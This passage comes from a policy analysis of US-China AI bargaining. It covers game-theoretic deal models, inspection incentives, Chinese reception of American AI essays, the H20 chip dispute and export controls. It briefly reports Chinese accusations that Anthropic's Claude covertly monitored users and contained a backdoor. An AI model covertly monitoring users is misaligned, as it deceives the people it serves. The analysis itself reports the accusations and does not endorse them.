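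Disagreement about who is winning is more damaging. No deal is acceptable to both countries if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than about 119%. If the American government puts its chance at 70% and the Chinese government puts its own at 50%, the total is 120%. Published measurements of the gap between the two countries' models differ enough to support such a disagreement, and each government may also know things about its own side's private models that the other doesn't.

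### Why a changing lead makes promises harder to believe

Suppose the two countries agree to split the benefits equally when each is equally likely to win the race, and the American chance of winning a renewed race later rises to 70%. The United States would then do better by racing than by keeping the deal, so it could demand at least 59% of the benefits. China can foresee this when it signs, so it has no reason to count on getting half. Now suppose the United States has a 70% chance of winning and secures 65% of the benefits, but its lead then disappears. China would accept a US share of at most 58% and would demand new terms, so American negotiators would have reason to doubt that China will keep the deal.

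No single share falls within both ranges. With these numbers, a fixed share can stay in range after p changes only if the change is smaller than about 19 percentage points. A deal is thus easier to reach when the lead is steady than when both sides expect it to change quickly. Anthropic hopes for a much longer lead, which gives Chinese officials a reason to doubt promises made today. American officials also have a reason to doubt Chinese promises, since Amodei expects China to make its own advanced chips eventually.

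Fearon used the same logic to explain preventive war. A declining state may attack even if it does not expect its rival to attack later, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival is stronger. In his model, the risk of war grows with the size of the expected shift in power and falls with the cost of fighting. The rising state can therefore gain by limiting its own growth if that removes the declining state's reason to attack. An AI agreement could do something similar by fixing each country's compute, so that if the race resumed, the odds would be roughly the same as when they signed.

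Compensating China with chips would be harder, because the chips would strengthen its position in any later race and therefore in later negotiations. Fearon saw this problem with strategic territory, such as the islands that Finland refused to give Stalin in 1939. He argued that it leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer changes the balance sharply. The United States could sell chips in small batches, so a gradual bargain would be easier than in a dispute over a single fortress.

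### Cheating first and letting inspectors in

A deal that both countries prefer to an open race can still fail if each would gain by secretly racing first. Suppose a secret start adds g to the cheater's chance of winning and brings back the full danger of a race. The countries can then divide the benefits in a way that keeps both honest only if g is below about 0.09. Aschenbrenner's argument against an early treaty implies a g far above this limit. If the winner of a race took only 70% of the benefits, the limit would rise to about 0.23.

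*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar comparison to judge which agreements would be stable. A country that breaks the deal raises its own chance of winning, but both countries lose the reduction in risk it provided. The most stable agreement is therefore the one that reduces risk the most and gives the least advantage to the first country to cheat.

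The leader may also need to concede more than its strength seems to require. With p = 0.7, a US share of 0.7 is well within the range, but China would cheat if doing so added more than about six points to its chance of winning. At a US share of 0.67, neither country would cheat for a gain of up to nine points. If the United States pressed its full advantage, it would get better terms on paper, but China would be more likely to break the deal.

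Inspections can make cheating harder to hide, but they may also reveal where a state's forces are and how to defeat them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled this trade-off with one state that might secretly arm and another that wants to watch it. The first state keeps the deal if the benefits it would lose when caught, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, outweigh what it hopes to gain by arming. Inspections raise that chance, but no deal will work if even the least intrusive inspections that would deter cheating reveal too much.

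Inspections can give a leader a reason to break its promise. Suppose the United States has agreed to a share of 0.65, and its inspectors learn enough about Chinese AI to raise its chance of winning a renewed race from 0.70 to above 0.77. The United States would then do better by breaking the deal. China could therefore refuse inspectors even if it had nothing illegal to hide, and American officials might easily take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

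Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI is especially hard to inspect because its military and civilian uses look alike and run through the whole economy. Inspectors would have to see a great deal, much of it secret. Miles Brundage is more hopeful about the most advanced systems, because they need so many chips that governments could account for most of the computing power without checking smaller systems.

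### What formal models of AI races add

In the small model, a deal comes with a share of the benefits. Most formal work on AI races instead studies whether two countries would both slow down without any payment. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equal countries choosing between a normal pace and a faster one that takes resources away from safety. If either speeds up, both face the added danger. Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 30% chance of coming first. If one country holds back, the other can raise its own chance of coming first from 50% to 70% by speeding up, which is worth 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16.

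If the shared cost is below 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each does better by speeding up no matter what the other does. If it is above 16, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and each country will hold back if it is confident that the other will. Distrust matters most here, and better information about the rival's behaviour can change the outcome. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that promises are unlikely to do the same, because no realistic commitment changes a state's incentives enough when its survival is at stake.

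Abraham and colleagues then extend the game over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. When AGI seems unlikely to arrive soon, the ordinary benefits of steady development matter more, and they can sustain restraint even where the prize of reaching AGI first would tempt a country to race. This is a reason to negotiate while AGI still seems distant, whichever country is ahead.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a lead for one country. Each country either pauses or races, and a country that races and wins faces a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both pause, the leader remains more likely to win. Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of winning, the winner takes the whole prize, and the model uses the paper's setting for well-informed rivals. Under the paper's formulas, the follower can then raise its chance of winning from 30% to about 66% by racing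 while the leader pauses. It will join the pause only if it considers a catastrophe at least 2.6 times as bad as winning is good. For the leader, that threshold is about 0.55 times, and in an even race it is about 1.6 times for both countries.

A larger lead thus makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. This weakens the claim that a lead makes China willing to negotiate, at least if the deal on offer is a pause that keeps the United States ahead without compensating China. In the small model, the follower would have more reason to stay in the deal if it got a larger share of the benefits or if the prize for winning were smaller. If the loser kept 30% of what a safe winner gets, the follower's threshold would drop from 2.6 to about 1.5.

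Tan (2025) finds in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that making the shared catastrophe worse does not slow the race to deploy AGI at all. Each player is deciding whether to deploy before a rival that is already racing. The catastrophe would hurt both players no matter which one caused it, so it does not affect a player's choice between going first and going second. Each rushes to be first because the loser gets almost nothing.

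This does not contradict the finding that shared danger creates room for a deal. In the small model, the room exists only because a deal lowers the danger from c to d. A country acting alone may be unable to lower it if its rival would run the same risk anyway. Fear of catastrophe is a reason to negotiate, but without an agreement it may not make anyone slow down. Tan's remedies include sharing the prize, which s represents in the small model, but a country that refuses to share its lead would rule that remedy out.

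### What the model leaves out

Neither government is a single actor. Some people may profit from a race while others bear most of the risk, a possibility that Fearon set aside. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents also compete in an election every four years, which favours short-term gains. China might trust one president and doubt the next, so no single value of h describes how far it trusts the United States.

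The two countries also bargain over much more than AI. Concessions on tariffs could make up for a poor share of AI's benefits, and a crisis over Taiwan could wreck a deal that both still wanted. Negotiators cannot transfer exactly 0.35 of AI's benefits. They would have to trade rough substitutes such as access to models, chip sales or limits on computing power, and the two sides might value these very differently.

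Nobody knows the true odds either. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it cannot establish whether c is 0.2 or 0.02. How much a deal would reduce the danger is just as uncertain. If a weak agreement lowered it only from 0.2 to 0.15, the room for a deal would be about 0.06, and that room would disappear if each country saw more than about a 6% chance that the other would cheat.

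## How race rhetoric is read in Beijing and used in Washington

In the small model, a deal fails once China thinks the United States is too likely to break it. Critics of race framing say that American speeches and essays are pushing Chinese distrust towards that point. Rhetoric could also prevent an agreement in ways the model leaves out, by discrediting advocates of cooperation in China or by committing American politicians so firmly to winning that they refuse a deal Beijing would sign.

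### What Chinese readers see of the American essays

AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) covers 61 mainland Chinese sources that discuss four American texts: *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, *The Adolescence of Technology* and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence. It found that 85% of the sources took no position on the text they described, and many relayed its warnings about AI in earnest. *The Adolescence of Technology* treats the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat, yet a popular WeChat account called Amodei "gentle and elegant" the day after he published it.

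Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four texts. For Amodei's essay, the figure was 18%. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, translated nearly the whole essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". According to AI Frontiers, writers and editors most likely made these cuts themselves, since the originals are freely available in China and some sources do discuss the rivalry.

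Chinese readers who know the essays only from this coverage have therefore learned more about the dangers of AI than about American plans to defeat China. *Situational Awareness*, which contains the most explicit of those plans, was covered in 13 articles, some of which appeared about a year late, after the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund made him newsworthy. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his essay, by treating AI as a matter of national security, makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. If so, the essay has probably done this more through its American readers than through the Chinese public.

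Media coverage is weaker evidence about officials, who can read the originals or have someone summarise them. Specialists certainly read the originals. Four days after Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, two scholars at a Shanghai university answered it point by point in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They accept that mandatory testing of the largest models would help with technical risks. But they add that it would be a small burden on Anthropic, which already does such tests, and a larger one on start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They also note that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use, and argue that the ban would apply everywhere if he were concerned with the safety of humanity.

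Chinese experts see a safety proposal as a way of serving American interests, which is close to what critics of race framing predict. The scholars base that reading partly on what Amodei wrote about a coalition of democracies and tighter chip controls in the same essay as his safety proposals.

Other Chinese commentary on Amodei's company, Anthropic, is harsher. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their models on its models' output. According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, many Chinese outlets replied that Anthropic had itself trained on internet data taken without permission, and compared it to a thief crying thief. A more generous column on the news site Guancha argued that Amodei worries about powerful AI in anyone's hands, and cited Anthropic's refusal to give the US military unlimited use of its models. Atlantic Council's *Chinese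 narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* describes commentators who think the company helped turn AI into a security issue and then suffered when the US government claimed control over the technology.

The most official response came on 30 August 2026 from Yuyuantantian, a social media account that belongs to the state broadcaster and often signals government thinking. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account said the United States was trying to make its safety boundaries "the default rules for the entire world". It called American proposals for control "an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies". It said the United States should prove, before any substantive talks, that American AI companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits.

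That post is the clearest evidence that people close to the Chinese government link American safety proposals with containment. It is weaker evidence that this link prevents agreements, because the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel the following month. A government about to negotiate has reason to sound reluctant, and China could use the accusation of containment to get better terms whether or not its leaders believed it.

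The post also complained about Anthropic's conduct, accusing its model Claude of covertly monitoring users. According to Bloomberg's sources, Chinese officials feared that Anthropic's Mythos could be used as an offensive weapon and asked why China could not use it for ordinary purposes. Anthropic had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025. At the time, Science and Technology Daily (2025), an official Chinese newspaper, connected such policies with an American wish to keep a "unilateral technological advantage". Chinese officials would have known about the block even if Amodei had never published an essay.

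### The fourth-best chip

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remarks about the H20 chip are the best-documented case of American words changing Chinese behaviour. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, which the company had designed to comply with the export controls. The administration reversed the decision in July, and Lutnick explained why on CNBC on 15 July. According to *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025), he described the H20 as roughly America's fourth-best chip. He said the United States wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build and to supply enough chips to make Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

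The *Financial Times* reported in August that senior Chinese leaders had found this insulting. Fudzilla's *China turns off Nvidia over loudmouth US trade chief* (2025) retells the report. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other agencies responded. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering the H20. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, asked firms to avoid all Nvidia chips. Several companies then cancelled or cut their orders, although Nvidia had seen enough interest earlier in the summer to ask TSMC to restart production.

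Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* explains why the word "addicted" was especially offensive. Britain fought the Opium Wars in the nineteenth century to keep selling opium in China, and Chinese historians often treat those wars as the start of the country's humiliation by foreign powers.

The timing supports the view that Lutnick's remarks mattered. According to Notebookcheck's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, the internet regulator issued its guidance within a week of the interview. The regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July. But the claim that it issued the guidance because leaders were offended comes from unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper, and the other accounts repeat that newspaper's report without independently confirming it.

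The regulator gave a different reason in public. In a notice translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that American experts considered tracking and remote shutdown technically mature. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any such features. The stated reason may have been a pretext, but a regulator could sincerely worry about tracking features, because US lawmakers had proposed them.

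China had also been trying to replace foreign chips for years. A source close to the regulators told the *Financial Times* only that the speech gave them "one more reason to intensify" their efforts. The ministries of commerce and foreign affairs were friendlier to Nvidia during the trade talks, so Lutnick may have helped one side of an argument inside the Chinese government, which is a smaller effect than putting off a willing buyer.

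China's treatment of a better chip suggests that Lutnick's remarks were not essential to its resistance to buying from Nvidia. In December 2025 the United States allowed sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful Nvidia chip. In January, according to Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*, Chinese authorities told customs agents not to let it in and gave no reason. They also approved 400,000 H200s for three large companies, so the ban was not complete. The main Chinese objections to buying do not depend on the remarks either. According to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of the Chinese debate, they concern dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off, the market for Chinese chips, security, and Nvidia's software, which makes it hard to switch.

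Lutnick's tone is also hard to separate from the policy he was describing. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that the administration's aim of keeping China dependent on American technology clashed with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Even if he had not used the word "addicted", Chinese planners could have worked out that aim from the policy. The remarks probably made the regulators act faster and more forcefully on something they already wanted to do.

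The episode is even weaker evidence about safety agreements, because nobody asked China to accept a limit or exchange information about risks. Lutnick was defending a decision to sell China more chips, and Beijing discouraged its companies from buying them. The case does show that officials can spoil a concession by how they describe it. The United States relaxed a control, and its own official described the relaxation as a trap.

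### The people in China who argue for cooperation

Chinese advocates of AI safety have to persuade their own government that working with foreigners is worthwhile. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) studies the most prominent of them, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. They include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Several had warned about catastrophic risks for years. In February 2025 the group launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they describe as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

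The association mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It does not appear to test models itself. Singer and colleagues think that the government supports it largely because China wants a role in global AI governance, and that economic growth matters more to Chinese leaders for now. This makes the advocates vulnerable to American attitudes, because the association has less to offer its government if the United States will not talk about safety. Singer and colleagues list among its difficulties hawkish attitudes in both countries, the Trump administration's preference for discussing AI's opportunities, and uncertainty about the future of CAISI, the American testing centre.

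Yet the advocates launched the association a few weeks after Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. Experts from the two countries also kept talking. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, counts 12 rounds of a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019. The dialogue has produced a joint glossary of AI terms, updated in January 2026. Private foundations pay for it, so it needs no money from either government. Researchers from both countries have also met five times since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and in Beijing in 2024 they agreed on five things AI systems should never do, such as copying themselves without permission.

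Li argues that unofficial cooperation grew while official cooperation collapsed, but that its results seldom reach policymakers. The Americans who attend the dialogues and those who brief Congress on China mostly belong to different professional circles. Talk of an AI race could widen that gap by making contact with Chinese experts look disloyal. But it has not stopped the experts from meeting, and it did not stop Trump and Xi from agreeing to start official talks in May 2026. Li had thought such talks might not happen under Trump.

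Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua centre behind the Brookings dialogue, makes the fullest Chinese case that rhetoric matters. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, argues that the two countries understand trust differently. Western governments tend to think that rules and transparency can build trust gradually. Chinese diplomats more often treat trust as a precondition, and think formal cooperation on sensitive technology with a rival they distrust is not worth the risk. If Xiao is right, hostile language does the most damage on the Chinese side, because Chinese officials will not begin the cooperation that might reduce their suspicion.

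If Chinese officials always required trust before cooperating, they would not have agreed to the AI dialogue or the incident channel, given the deep distrust Xiao describes. Xiao allows for exceptions. AI accidents cross borders, so the two countries could cooperate on narrow technical risks to avoid miscalculation, even before they trust each other. Requiring trust first is also useful in bargaining, because it is a way of asking the other government to make the first concession.

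Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, Xiao (2026) warned in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that safety cooperation becomes politically difficult if governments treat every advance in AI as one side's gain and the other's loss. Xiao's example was the talk of "winning the AI race" that dominates US policy debates. Xiao also reported that experts from both countries shared many concerns, including the loss of human control over AI, and were still discussing them seriously.

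By September the dialogue had not yet held its first meeting. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, moderate narratives that present every development in AI as strategic rivalry, and protect technical exchanges so that researchers could attend without fearing trouble travelling later. Xiao criticised Washington for seeking talks about shared risks while expanding its restrictions, and Beijing for not publishing an agenda or specific goals of its own. Chinese authorities had also added to the distrust by announcing that they had found a backdoor in Claude.

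Xiao's articles are evidence of what a well-connected Chinese advocate finds difficult, though an advocate also has reason to ask the stronger side for restraint. None describes a specific agreement that Chinese officials rejected because of American language. Xiao's requests are modest and do not include asking the United States to give up its lead or lift the chip controls before talking. Washington filed the November rule on renting computing power days before the Shenzhen meeting. That was the kind of step Xiao wanted both sides to avoid, but the two presidents still agreed on a principle for military AI.

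### How American leaders use the lead to refuse rules

In Washington, race framing can influence a deal even if no Chinese official hears it. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that Bessent told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026 that "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". He ranked that risk above safety and job losses. He also said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and concluded that the United States had to stay ahead.

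Bessent is in charge of economic relations with China and helps lead US AI policy, so his ranking of the risks has practical consequences. In the small model, American complacency about the danger of a race removes most of the room for a deal. A negotiator who thinks falling behind is the worst outcome would accept an incident channel, which wouldn't reduce the US lead, but would have trouble accepting a ceiling on training compute, even one that also bound China, if it let China catch up in other ways.

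Bessent's explanation of China's motives may be right, but he gave no evidence for it. The Chinese foreign ministry had given a different reason in May, saying that the two countries needed to work together on AI development and governance because they were the leading AI powers. Neither statement reliably explains why Chinese leaders agreed. Bessent was defending the administration's policy, and a Chinese spokesman was unlikely to say that China was negotiating because it was behind.

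Trump expressed a similar view at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told the leaders there that AI, which he calls "super intelligence" or SI, was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that required careful management. According to Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), he said he was proud that the United States led the world in the technology and opposed any "globalist regulation" to control or suppress it. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has "robust regulation" instead. The difference matters because an opponent of globalist rules could still accept strict American ones or a deal with China alone.

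Trump's position leaves room for such a deal. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence. The ministry described no specific safety mechanism. The US government has taken a similar position at the United Nations, where Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI in September 2025. China supported international oversight at the same meeting.

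These refusals would strongly support the critics' case if the race had caused them. But American leaders may already dislike regulation and find China a convenient argument against it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies used this argument long before the current administration. Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data, and said that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind China. Without the race, a politician who wants fewer rules could cite jobs or free speech instead.

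The race argument still helps such politicians persuade others, including people who would support safety rules if they did not fear China. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, used a 2018 survey of 2,000 adults to test how easily the argument sways the American public. Respondents were randomly assigned to four groups. All of them read about an emerging AI arms race between the United States and China, and three groups also read an argument: a nationalist case for staying ahead, a warning about the risks of an arms race, or an appeal to common humanity. Everyone then rated two policies, investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind and working hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

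On average, respondents weakly supported both policies. The nationalist argument changed little, and the warning about an arms race reduced support for military investment. So Americans did not see keeping up with China and cooperating with it as opposites, even after reading a short nationalist argument. The experiment cannot measure the effect of hearing the same message for years, and it took place long before most people had used a chatbot. It also tested the public, but officials and senators would have to approve an agreement, and their careers may depend on appearing tough on China.

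### Whether a change of tone would help

Defenders of a US lead can reply that Beijing pays more attention to US actions than to US rhetoric. Mueller's advice that foreign governments trust actions over words fits much of the Chinese record. The commentary that Wang and Delach review focuses on how the United States sold the H20, stopped without warning and then started again. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the trust that such changes had damaged. Softer rhetoric during those months would not have made the supply of chips more reliable.

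China's leaders also want independence from American technology for economic growth, national pride and military strength, and would want it even if American politicians never mentioned a race. In 2017, five years before the United States restricted advanced AI chips as a class, the State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. A softer American tone therefore would not make China stop building its own chips, but an agreement on AI risks does not require it to stop.

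Rhetoric matters most when an action can be read in several ways. A licence requirement for advanced chips could be a narrow military precaution or part of a plan to keep China poor. Sullivan's call for "as large of a lead as possible" and Moolenaar's description of China as "our foremost enemy" make the second reading easier to believe. Officials in Beijing who favour cooperation then have to argue that the Americans do not mean what they say. Safety proposals are also easier to read as hostile when they appear alongside plans to isolate China, as the Fudan scholars' reply to Amodei shows.

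American leaders could easily remove some of this ambiguity by explaining what a control is for and what would lead them to relax it. But a Chinese official who already suspected containment would have little reason to believe them. If the United States held back a planned restriction until after a meeting, as Xiao suggests, it would lose a few weeks of enforcement and face some criticism in Congress. By Kydd's reasoning, Beijing should take that more seriously than a friendlier speech, although the sacrifice is small enough that a government with hostile plans could make it too.

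## How chip export controls change Chinese beliefs and incentives

Unlike American speeches, which Chinese officials can ignore, chip export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Critics argue that the controls have taught Chinese officials to expect American limits on AI, including those proposed for safety, to hold China back. The controls also make Chinese chips more profitable, and they would leave China worse off if both countries agreed to stop AI development where it stands. Washington loosened some of the controls in 2025 and 2026, which allows a rough check of whether Beijing's behaviour changes when they ease.

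### From chip limits to safety limits

On 6 March 2023, five months after the United States introduced its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, Xi told representatives of private business that Western countries led by the United States had subjected China to "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" (CCTV, *正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展*, 2023). He was speaking of the five years since the Party congress of October 2017, nearly all of which had passed before the controls began, and he mentioned neither chips nor AI. The controls are therefore unlikely to have created this belief, though they may have confirmed it.

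China repeated its objection to the chip controls in its main statement on AI safety in October 2023. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) called for testing AI according to risk and always keeping it under human control. It also claimed an equal right for all countries to develop AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", and opposed disrupting the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". China released the initiative a day after Washington tightened the chip rules, but a document on so many subjects almost certainly took longer than a day to write, so the complaint was probably aimed at the controls already in force. The Commerce Ministry responded to the new rules separately and more angrily, accusing the United States of "unilateral bullying", according to the state-run newspaper Global Times.

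ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* interprets the initiative as an attempt to protect China's access to AI, using language borrowed from British and American safety proposals. It argues that the borrowed language could make collaboration easier, but that the initiative's complaints make new conflicts more likely. At the first official US-China AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, the two countries discussed AI's risks, and Chinese envoys also protested against American "restrictions and pressure", according to SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites ‘Misuse’ of AI by China*.

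In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. In the next sentence, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Xi accepts the aim of safety here but objects to one country deciding alone what counts as a threat.

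Six weeks later Yuyuantantian, the state broadcaster's social media account, raised the same objection about the coming AI dialogue. It called for a clear line between "genuine security threats" and "mere technological competition" and, as Bloomberg quoted it, wanted all participants to draw that line together. The original Chinese post (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026) opens with the question of how Anthropic, a company convinced that it was saving humanity, had become a synonym for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony".

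Chinese officials could reasonably worry that AI safety limits, such as a ceiling on training compute, might end up aimed at China as chip controls were. A compute ceiling would ration the same resource as the controls, which began partly as a safety idea, according to The Cairo Review. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Chinese officials have seen Washington use national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and fear that AI safety could become a similar tool.

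Yet the controls have not made AI safety suspect in China. Thorbecke cites figures from Concordia AI, a research group, showing that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier model safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Companies are further behind, since only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, notes that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to speak publicly about artificial general intelligence and the need to evaluate its safety.

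The suspicion applies to American proposals, especially when they come with demands for tighter controls. Anthropic published its *2028* paper on 14 May 2026, the day Xi welcomed Trump in Beijing. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026), an article in the official Science and Technology Daily, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that Anthropic had urged Washington to slow Chinese AI rather than advocating dialogue. The paper did support dialogue with Chinese experts, but Liang and Hu gave it no credit for that.

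This is good evidence that the controls make Beijing less receptive to American safety proposals, but it doesn't establish that they have prevented a US-China agreement. A 2025 Cairo Review essay argues that US policy had blocked progress on an international safety regime and would continue to do so, but it names no agreement that China would otherwise have signed. The AI dialogue and the incident channel came later, with most of the controls still in place. Even a compute ceiling would meet Yuyuantantian's demand for a jointly drawn line if the two governments wrote it together.

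### Scarcity and the return on Chinese chips

Before the controls, Chinese companies had little reason to buy Chinese AI chips, because Nvidia's were faster and most developers wrote their programs for Nvidia's CUDA software. Chinese chipmakers needed customers in order to improve their chips, but the chips were not good enough to attract them. The controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Chinese chipmakers faced much weaker competition there.

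Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Its buyers include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Morgan Stanley estimates that the Chinese market for AI chips could reach $67 billion by 2030. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, plans to double its capacity for 7-nanometre chips this year and is running trial production of a 5-nanometre process, according to the newsletter AI Central. It is using older lithography machines that the designers of the US controls had hoped would be inadequate.

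The money has not yet produced much computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because high-bandwidth memory is scarce. The estimate includes chips made with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and with slower substitutes. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease as Chinese memory production grows towards 2030.

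David Feith, who supports the controls, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that puts US production in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300, a recent chip. The estimate for Huawei is 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1% to 2% of the US total. Part of the gap is due to chip quality. Feith says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027, and that Huawei's newest chip is still weaker than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

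The US ban on finished chips makes it more profitable to produce Chinese ones, while the restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment make it harder. Critics who say the controls are building a Chinese chip industry are right that the controls bring it more money, but so far they are mostly wrong that the controls increase its output. Output could rise once Chinese memory makers catch up, and the controls would then have helped finance an industry that the United States cannot cut off.

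It is harder to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI, because these estimates measure missing chips rather than months of delay. The controls account for a good part of the sevenfold gap in compute, but not all of it, since American companies would probably have bought more than Chinese ones under any rules. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that three million H200 chips would give China more AI compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also talked publicly about shortages.

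The effect on models must be smaller. China's best models trail the best US models by three to eight months on broad measures. The controls explain all of that gap if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up, and less of it if they would have trailed anyway. The controls could have caused a longer delay only if China would otherwise be ahead now.

The Cairo Review raises a more dangerous possibility, that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan if they believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence using chips made there. The controls could add to that temptation, because China loses less from a halt in Taiwan's production of advanced chips if it can't buy most of them. But the essay offers no evidence that Chinese leaders reason this way, and China would lose far more than access to chips if it attacked Taiwan.

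### Why a freeze looks worse from behind

If the two governments agreed to build no more AI data centres, the United States would keep roughly 88% of their combined AI compute, because it has received about seven times as much as China. If AI's benefits were divided in proportion to compute, China would get about 12% of them. In the small model with a 20% danger of catastrophe in a race and 5% under a deal, China would do better to refuse this deal if it thought it had more than about a 14% chance of winning the race.

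China's AI models are only months behind those of the US, but its chips are far behind, which gives it a particular reason to dislike a freeze on chips. Chip controls strengthen that reason because they widen the gap in hardware more than the gap in models.

Other kinds of limit would treat China better. A cap on the compute used in any single training run would restrain American companies first, and Chinese companies could keep using more compute until they reached it too. A halt on new capabilities could either let China catch up with the best American models or hold each country at its current level, which would preserve China's lag of a few months. Chinese opposition to being locked in behind the US therefore counts against some pauses much more than others.

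China's interest in a freeze also depends on whether it expects the gap to widen or narrow. If Feith is right that the difference in chip quality could more than double by 2027, China ought to want a freeze soon. But China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) argues that the American lead is narrowing and that shared algorithms are much harder to contain than hardware. If China's leaders believe that, a freeze would deny them gains they expect to make. American supporters of controls and Chinese state media are giving their governments opposite forecasts, and disagreement about which side is gaining can leave no agreement that both would accept.

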